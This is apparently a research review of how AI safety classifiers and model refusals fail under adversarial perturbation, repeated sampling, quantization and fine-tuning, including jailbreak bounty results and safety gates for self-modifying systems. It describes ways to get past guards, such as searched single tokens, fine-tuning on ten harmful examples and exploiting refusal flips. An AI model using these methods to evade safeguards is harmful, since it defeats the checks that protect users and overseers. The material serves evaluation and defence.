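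In Larsen's data, the measured compliance rate depended on the judge. On the same 35,005 replies, one judge found compliance in 5.6% and another in 8.3%, although they agreed on 89% of the labels. If partial answers also count as unsafe, the rates are 13.0% and 19.6%.

A judge's false alarms add up when an attack gets many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, 100 harmless replies produce a false success 63% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack based on repeated sampling went from appearing strongest to being weakest after a correction for the judge's false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

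### Averages and the worst case

A company whose chatbot retrieves documents can take the 10.9% reported by She et al. as a rough warning about ordinary use, but not as an estimate of what happens when someone searches for a change that flips the verdict.

Bassani and Sanchez's figures for Llama Guard 3 illustrate that whether a perturbation was found by search matters more than its size. A typo in every keyword made the model miss 6 to 13% of the unsafe prompts. Choosing the worst kind of typo for each prompt raised this to 20%, and a single token selected by an attack program raised it to 54%, even though that token can take fewer edits than the typos.

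Repeated attempts make even rare flips dangerous. If 300 random changes produce no flip, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the chance of a flip is below about 1%. But even if the chance were only 0.1% per attempt, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. In Larsen's data, 454 combinations of prompt and model produced at least one compliant reply. For half of these combinations, an attacker could expect to get a compliant reply in about two attempts or fewer.

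Testing can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the failures already found, whereas a certificate guarantees that no edit it covers will flip the classification.

### Classifiers in use

Most of these studies test open models in the laboratory. The most detailed public results for commercial systems are Anthropic's, and they cover the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first generation raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. It also reports that participants in a bug bounty, which pays people to break the system, found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all questions in a field.

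*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial run alongside the live service. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. These are good results, and they show that the classifier seldom interrupts people and was hard for these testers to break. They don't measure how often small perturbations flip its classifications.

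The paper also reports serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against a newer design that reads each reply together with its prompt. The second rate is less than half the first, but with so few vulnerabilities, a split at least this favourable to the newer design would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two designs were equally weak and the attempts comparable.

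Test results for an intermediate version of the system depended heavily on who did the testing. Participants in the bounty made 569,000 attempts against it without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the failed attempts had not established that the system was safe in the worst case.

Evidence on false alarms in daily use is mostly anecdotal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected its filters to intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and an immunologist reported triggering them with standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the filters switched the conversation to a weaker model after the question "What is protein?", but that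 the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. The filters may be unstable, but Anthropic was working to reduce false alarms at the time and may have adjusted them in between. Users can't tell which explanation is right, but Anthropic could check by running the question repeatedly through the same version of the filters.

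## Small changes to model weights

Operators often compress a model to save memory, fine-tune it on new data or replace it with a newer version. Each of these changes can alter safety verdicts even if the prompts stay the same.

### Which model changes

Changing the guard model's weights may change how it classifies the same text. If an operator changes the main model instead, the guard still applies the same rule, but the main model may produce different replies, and a larger or smaller share of them may be unsafe. A probe's classifications can change even when its own weights stay fixed, because it takes the main model's activations as input, and updating the main model changes them.

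Each case needs a different test. After compressing a guard, the operator can rerun it on texts it has already judged and count how many verdicts change. After compressing the main model, the operator has to collect new replies, because the old ones came from the old weights. After updating a model that has a probe, the operator has to run old texts through the new model and compare the probe's scores with the earlier ones.

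Most of the evidence is about changes to the main model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also destroy a guard model's boundary between safe and unsafe. After such training, Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and all its outputs became ambiguous. An operator would probably notice this, but until then, a system that lets messages through unless the guard clearly labels them unsafe would have no protection.

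### The margin bound for weights

The margin certificate for inputs has a counterpart for weights. Let θ be the list of all the network's weights, Δθ a change to them, and γ(x) the lead of the correct class over the runner-up on input x. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that any change that alters the verdict on x must satisfy

γ(x) ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) · L_θ · ‖Δθ‖,

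where L_θ is the Lipschitz constant of the scores as a function of the weights and the bars stand for the p-norm. For Euclidean length the first factor is √2, so the verdict on x cannot change while ‖Δθ‖ is less than γ(x)/(√2·L_θ).

When the input is fixed and the weights vary, the constant L_θ depends on the input, whereas the certificate for inputs can use one constant for every input. For example, a single-layer classifier has scores Wx. Changing W by ΔW moves the scores by ΔW·x, which has length at most ‖ΔW‖·‖x‖, so L_θ is ‖x‖. With a lead of 2, the verdict is stable for weight changes up to 0.14 if x has length 10, but only up to 0.014 if x has length 100. An operator would have to calculate the bound for each prompt or use the largest constant that any permitted prompt can produce.

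With more layers, the constant also depends on the weights. If the score is w₂·w₁·x, it changes with w₁ at a rate of w₂·x, which has no upper limit if w₂ can be any number. A finite constant therefore exists only for weights within a bounded region around the current ones.

The bound covers the worst possible change, which can be far more damaging than a typical one. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports measurements in which ordinary 4-bit rounding changes a typical weight matrix by about 9% of its length. Suppose a guard's last layer has a two-row weight matrix of length 5 and reads 4,096 activations with a combined length of 10. A 9% change has length 0.45 and could reduce the lead by up to 1.41 × 10 × 0.45, or about 6.4. A random change of the same length would typically move the lead by only 0.07. Compression might therefore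 leave most verdicts unchanged, even if the operator can't certify them.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of each of four open chat models in a random direction to see when the models would stop refusing harmful requests. They scaled the direction to match the length of each layer's weights, so a step of α = 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its length. At each step, the model answered 80 requests from AdvBench, and a program searched the replies for typical refusal phrases.

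Near the original weights, the models refused as often as before. Beyond a certain distance, refusal collapsed almost at once, in a drop that Peng and colleagues compare to a step function. They call the region where refusal holds the "safety basin". Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna all had one, though its width and depth varied. The models' scores on tests of mathematics, history and policy declined gradually instead. (A model that writes nonsense also produces no refusal phrases, but Peng and colleagues report that the text was still fluent where refusal had collapsed.)

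One plausible explanation is that the model refuses when some internal score is above a threshold. Changes to the weights can then shift the scores without changing the refusal rate, as long as the scores stay above the threshold. If most requests start about equally far above it, most refusals will fail at about the same distance from the original weights. AdvBench requests are openly harmful, so their scores may start unusually far above the threshold.

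The results were different for jailbreak prompts. Peng and colleagues tried six on Llama 2. Only four worked on the original weights, and some slight changes to the weights made the model considerably safer against them. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense if the attacks were fitted closely to one set of weights. Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker could respond by fitting a prompt to several altered copies of the model at once.

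### Random directions and chosen ones

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can move a model's weights out of the safety basin, the region in which the model remains safe. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 AdvBench requests, up from 0.2%. When Peng and colleagues trained the original model on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, compliance stayed at 0.2%.

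A wide basin in random directions does not rule this out, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular one. For n weights, the typical cosine between two random directions is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 for a model with seven billion weights. Suppose refusal fails once the weights have moved one unit in a specific direction. A random change would typically have to be about 100,000 units long to move them that far in that direction, but training can move them directly along it. For this reason, Peng and colleagues plotted the path of fine-tuning along the line from the initial weights to the final ones rather than along a random direction.

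They also propose the average refusal rate within the basin as a measure of how well a model will withstand fine-tuning. Llama 2 scored higher than Vicuna on this measure and complied slightly less often after fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples (85.2% against 89.2%). This is weak support for the measure, because it compares only two models and both had lost nearly all their refusals.

### Eight-bit copies

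Quantization rounds a model's weights so that they can be stored in fewer bits. The rounding error is neither random nor chosen to make the model unsafe. Kaya compared three small chat models, each with three to four billion weights, with quantized copies. The originals use 16 bits per weight, while a 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values.

The forced-start test gave the model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place, and checked whether the model would continue. The free-start test gave the model 400 jailbreak prompts and let it begin the reply itself. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The models always output their most probable token, so sampling seeds could not affect the replies. When Kaya reran 100 prompts on the original weights of two models, every reply was identical.

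The 8-bit copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet in the forced-start test they wrote a different reply to most prompts. A tiny change in the weights can alter one early token, which then changes the rest of the reply. The judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% with Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% with Qwen3-4B. The overall rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points respectively, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

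### Stable rates and stable verdicts

A stable rate does not mean that the individual verdicts are stable. If a share a of prompts goes from safe to unsafe and a share b goes from unsafe to safe, then

flip rate = a + b, and change in the unsafe rate = a − b.

The rate stays the same whenever equal numbers of labels change in each direction, however many change. In an extreme example from Kaya's data, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B got a different label from the original on 104 of the 562 prompts (18.5%) in the forced-start test. Of these, 52 changed in each direction, so the rate stayed the same.

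Someone who grades a model only by its share of unsafe replies can ignore such flips between refusal and compliance. But they matter to an operator who has tested specific dangerous prompts and wants to know that the compressed model still refuses each one. They also help an attacker, who needs only the prompts that changed from refusal to compliance.

Flips alone are poor evidence that quantization had an effect, because random sampling also causes them. When Kaya sampled tokens at random, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. Kaya therefore looks for changes in the rate and uses the 8-bit copy as a baseline.

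### Four-bit copies

The 4-bit copies showed two clear shifts, in opposite directions. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of prompts the model complied with.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two shifts were significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2% (+6.2 points), and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 45.0% to 34.8% (−10.3 points). Kaya also labelled 800 of the forced-start replies by hand. By those labels, Qwen's shift was +19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. Most of the disagreements between the hand labels and the judge were over replies cut off at the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply.

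The Llama copy refused ordinary safe requests about as often as the original, but it refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognising harm. This comparison was not part of Kaya's registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

These shifts are compatible with the safety basin. Peng and colleagues used plain harmful requests, which aligned models refuse firmly, while Kaya used forced starts and jailbreaks, where many replies are close to the boundary between refusing and complying. On the same 562 requests without a forced start, compliance stayed below 7% for every model, with or without 4-bit rounding.

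### Whether the rounding error matters or only its size

To test whether a model responds in the same way to any weight change of a given size, Kaya calculated the rounding error E, the difference between the rounded and original weights, and added altered versions of it to the original weights. Some versions were E reversed, halved or doubled. Six others were random errors of the same size as E, made by shuffling its values or drawing new ones from a normal distribution.

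| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

The random errors averaged close to zero, and reversing the real error reversed the direction of the effect. Neither reversed copy differed significantly from the original, but both clearly differed from the copy with the real error. The effect grew almost in proportion to the error. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error rather than on a general tendency of the model.

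This seems right, but an operator deploys only one copy, so an average near zero is not very reassuring. Individual random errors moved Llama by as much as seven points. The standard deviation of the six was about five points, so the shift from real rounding was roughly two standard deviations from their mean. Six draws are too few to show whether rounding is unusually harmful or whether any error of this size sometimes has such an effect. Kaya acknowledges that they give only a rough idea of the distribution.

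The number of bits doesn't predict the result either. AWQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, didn't shift either model's rate, but it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's.

### Whether quality predicts safety

Compression can change a model's safety without noticeably changing how well it writes, but developers often check the writing and assume that the model's safety is intact. Kaya's half-size error barely changed how well Llama predicted ordinary text, probably too little for a routine check to detect, but it lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

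Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 combinations of six models and various storage formats. In nine of them, answer quality rose or fell by less than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a copy of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, made with a method called GPTQ, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68. Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar also compared each measure of quality with each measure of safety. In all 36 pairs, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

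The two studies disagree about some copies of the same model. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often. Kaya found that AWQ caused no significant change and GPTQ slightly reduced compliance. Kadadekar measured refusals of direct requests, while Kaya used jailbreaks, and the studies used copies made with different software. Such disagreements are to be expected if each copy has its own rounding error with its own effect. The studies agree on Q4_K_M, which changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's data.

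Neither study found a reliable warning sign inside the models. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's activations that largely controls refusal. In Kadadekar's copies, this direction barely changed (its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97), even where refusal rates fell sharply. Kaya found that rounding shifted activations along this direction as predicted, but the same shift occurred in copies that behaved normally.

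Kadadekar got better results with a simpler index based on changes in how refusals begin and how long they are. It flagged all nine dangerous copies and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed copies. But Kadadekar set its threshold using these same copies, so an operator would have to recalibrate it for other models. For now, the only dependable check is to run safety tests on the exact copy that will be deployed.

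### Classifiers that read another model's embeddings

Updating the main model can also break a classifier that reads its embeddings. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models. They shifted the embeddings of the test comments to imitate an update, without retraining the classifiers. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for a classifier that guesses.

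They report that a shift of 0.02, which they describe as about one degree, cut the ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8, so an operator who monitored only confidence could miss the failure.

The figure of one degree is wrong for the main kind of noise they used. They scaled each embedding to length 1, added an independent random number with standard deviation 0.02 to every coordinate, and scaled the result back to length 1. The embeddings had 896 or 1,024 coordinates, so the noise had a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6 or slightly more. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, and rescaling doesn't change that angle.

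A shift of one degree does fit another kind of drift in the study, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. Apart from a slight effect of the rescaling, this adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, so the ranking of the comments, and therefore the ROC-AUC, should hardly change. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that every kind of drift, at its largest size, brought the ROC-AUC close to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. A uniform shift could still change many classifications by pushing scores across the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not measure such changes.

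Their explanation for the collapse doesn't work numerically either. They assume that a typical score is one unit from the threshold and that noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Noise of that size would flip only about 5% of such verdicts, far too few to make them no better than guessing.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes its embeddings harder to classify. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion weights to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so the result could be due to the difference in size.

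Sahoo and colleagues also simulated the drift, and they caution that real updates may move embeddings differently. Their advice to retest or retrain a classifier after every update to the model that supplies its embeddings is still sensible, because an update may change those embeddings. But the study doesn't establish that a one-degree shift can break a classifier.

### Accepting only weights within a verified ball

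A developer could turn the margin bound into a rule for accepting updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own weights and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. The gate starts from weights θ₀ that have passed a thorough safety check with margin m. If the safety score has Lipschitz constant L in the weights, it can't fall by m within a distance of m/L. The gate therefore accepts new weights θ only if

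‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

For example, with a margin of 0.3 and a constant L of 45, the radius is about 0.0067. Checking a proposal requires only a distance calculation. If L is correct, the gate never accepts unsafe weights, but it also rejects safe weights outside the ball. To move beyond the ball, the developer has to run the full safety check on a new point and draw a new ball around it.

Scrivens contrasts this with a gate that classifies each proposal from some of its features. Let δ be the share of unsafe proposals that such a gate accepts and TPR the share of safe ones. If safe and unsafe proposals overlap in those features, then under mild conditions

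TPR ≤ C · δ^β, with β less than 1.

Making δ very small therefore makes TPR small too. Over an endless series of proposals, a developer wants the δ values to have a finite sum, so that the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and the TPR values to have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops. Scrivens proves that no classifier gate achieves both if δ for the nth proposal falls like 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1. The result does not apply to some schedules in which δ falls more slowly.

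For a limited number of proposals N and a total risk budget B, the expected number of safe proposals the gate can accept is at most

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and Δ is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. With N = 100, B = 1 and Δ = 1, δ is 0.01 per proposal and the gate can accept about 9% of the safe ones. Over a million proposals, the limit is 87. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for the ball, assuming that it accepts half of all proposals.

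### Whether the ball gate escapes the limit on classifiers

The contrast is less fundamental than Scrivens presents it. The ball gate also sorts weights into accepted and rejected, so it is a classifier in the ordinary sense. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the theorem assumes that any region containing safe proposals also contains unsafe ones. A correct ball contains only safe weights, so that assumption is false for a gate that receives all the weights and is given the ball's location. The theorem limits gates that receive only a summary in which safe and unsafe weights look alike. The ball gate's advantage comes from its extra information: a checked starting point, that point's margin and a valid constant.

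Counting accepted proposals also favours small steps. In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested both kinds of gate on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot. At the step size used for the classifiers, the ball gate accepted none of the proposals. It accepted all 500 only when the steps were about 30 times smaller.

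### Estimated and provable constants

The guarantee holds only if L is a true upper bound. Scrivens calculated provable constants for networks with up to 17,408 weights, but these were much larger than the estimates from sampling. For the largest network, the estimate was 8.5 and the provable constant was 6,533, so the provable radius was almost 770 times smaller than the radius based on the estimate.

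Estimates can fail even for small networks. Scrivens tested the ball gate on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles, using five random seeds. Four runs had no errors, but in the fifth the gate accepted six unsafe proposals in 400 checks.

For language models, Scrivens relied on estimates. The first test used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and changed only 147,456 weights added to the model. Scrivens measured how quickly the safety score changed in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a precaution, which gave L = 0.168. But random directions can miss the steepest one. If the score changed in only one direction among the 147,456, the steepest of 100 random probes would typically show a slope about 140 times too small, which is far more than a factor of five can correct.

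With a margin m of 16.31, m/L is about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the starting weights. All 50 random samples inside this radius were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe. Scrivens reports only that the eight were more than 3.8 units away (1.5 times the radius). If any of them was closer than 97, the estimate of L is wrong, because a valid L would make every point within that distance safe.

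The 50 safe samples are also limited evidence. They are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% for random changes, and are weak evidence about changes selected by training. The reported TPR of 0.352 is 50 out of 142, the share of all the safe samples that lay inside the ball. It therefore depends on how many samples Scrivens drew inside and outside the ball, and doesn't predict how often the gate would accept a real update.

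Scrivens also derives a formula for a provable constant in transformers. For a network the size of GPT-2, it gives a radius of 0.00018 per layer, enough for an estimated 3.5 steps of fine-tuning. The correct radius may be even smaller, because the constants in the calculation appear to leave out how much later layers can amplify a change, although the derivation includes it.

### What "safe" meant in the tests

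The GPT-2 test counted a model as "safe" if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. The test therefore checked whether small weight changes preserved the model's general ability to predict text, not whether its outputs were harmful. Kadadekar's results show that a model can keep its quality and still lose most of its refusals.

The companion paper used a test closer to the usual meaning of safety. Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and counted the model as safe if it passed ten adversarial prompts. The gate accepted 158 steps without running the prompts. The other 42 fell outside the current ball, so Scrivens ran the prompts on them, and all 42 passed. In a second test with 50 prompts, the gate accepted 151 steps without running the prompts, 20 of the other 49 failed, and the final model was not safe. Scrivens takes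 the similar share of accepted steps in both tests as evidence that the gate works with any safety test. But the gate only measures distance, so the similar share doesn't show that the accepted steps were safe.

Scrivens also used too large a margin to calculate the radius. The margin was 1.0, the score of a model that passes every prompt, but in the 50-prompt test a score of 0.98 counted as unsafe. Even a model with a perfect score was therefore at most 0.02 from failing. With a margin of 0.02 and the same constant, the radius would be 50 times smaller.

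A smaller radius would still not give a guarantee, because the share of prompts passed has no finite Lipschitz constant. The share jumps whenever one reply changes from a pass to a fail, and Kaya's 8-bit copies show that very small weight changes can cause this. A continuous score, such as the probability that the model refuses, would remove the jumps, but the developer would still need a provable constant small enough to allow useful updates.
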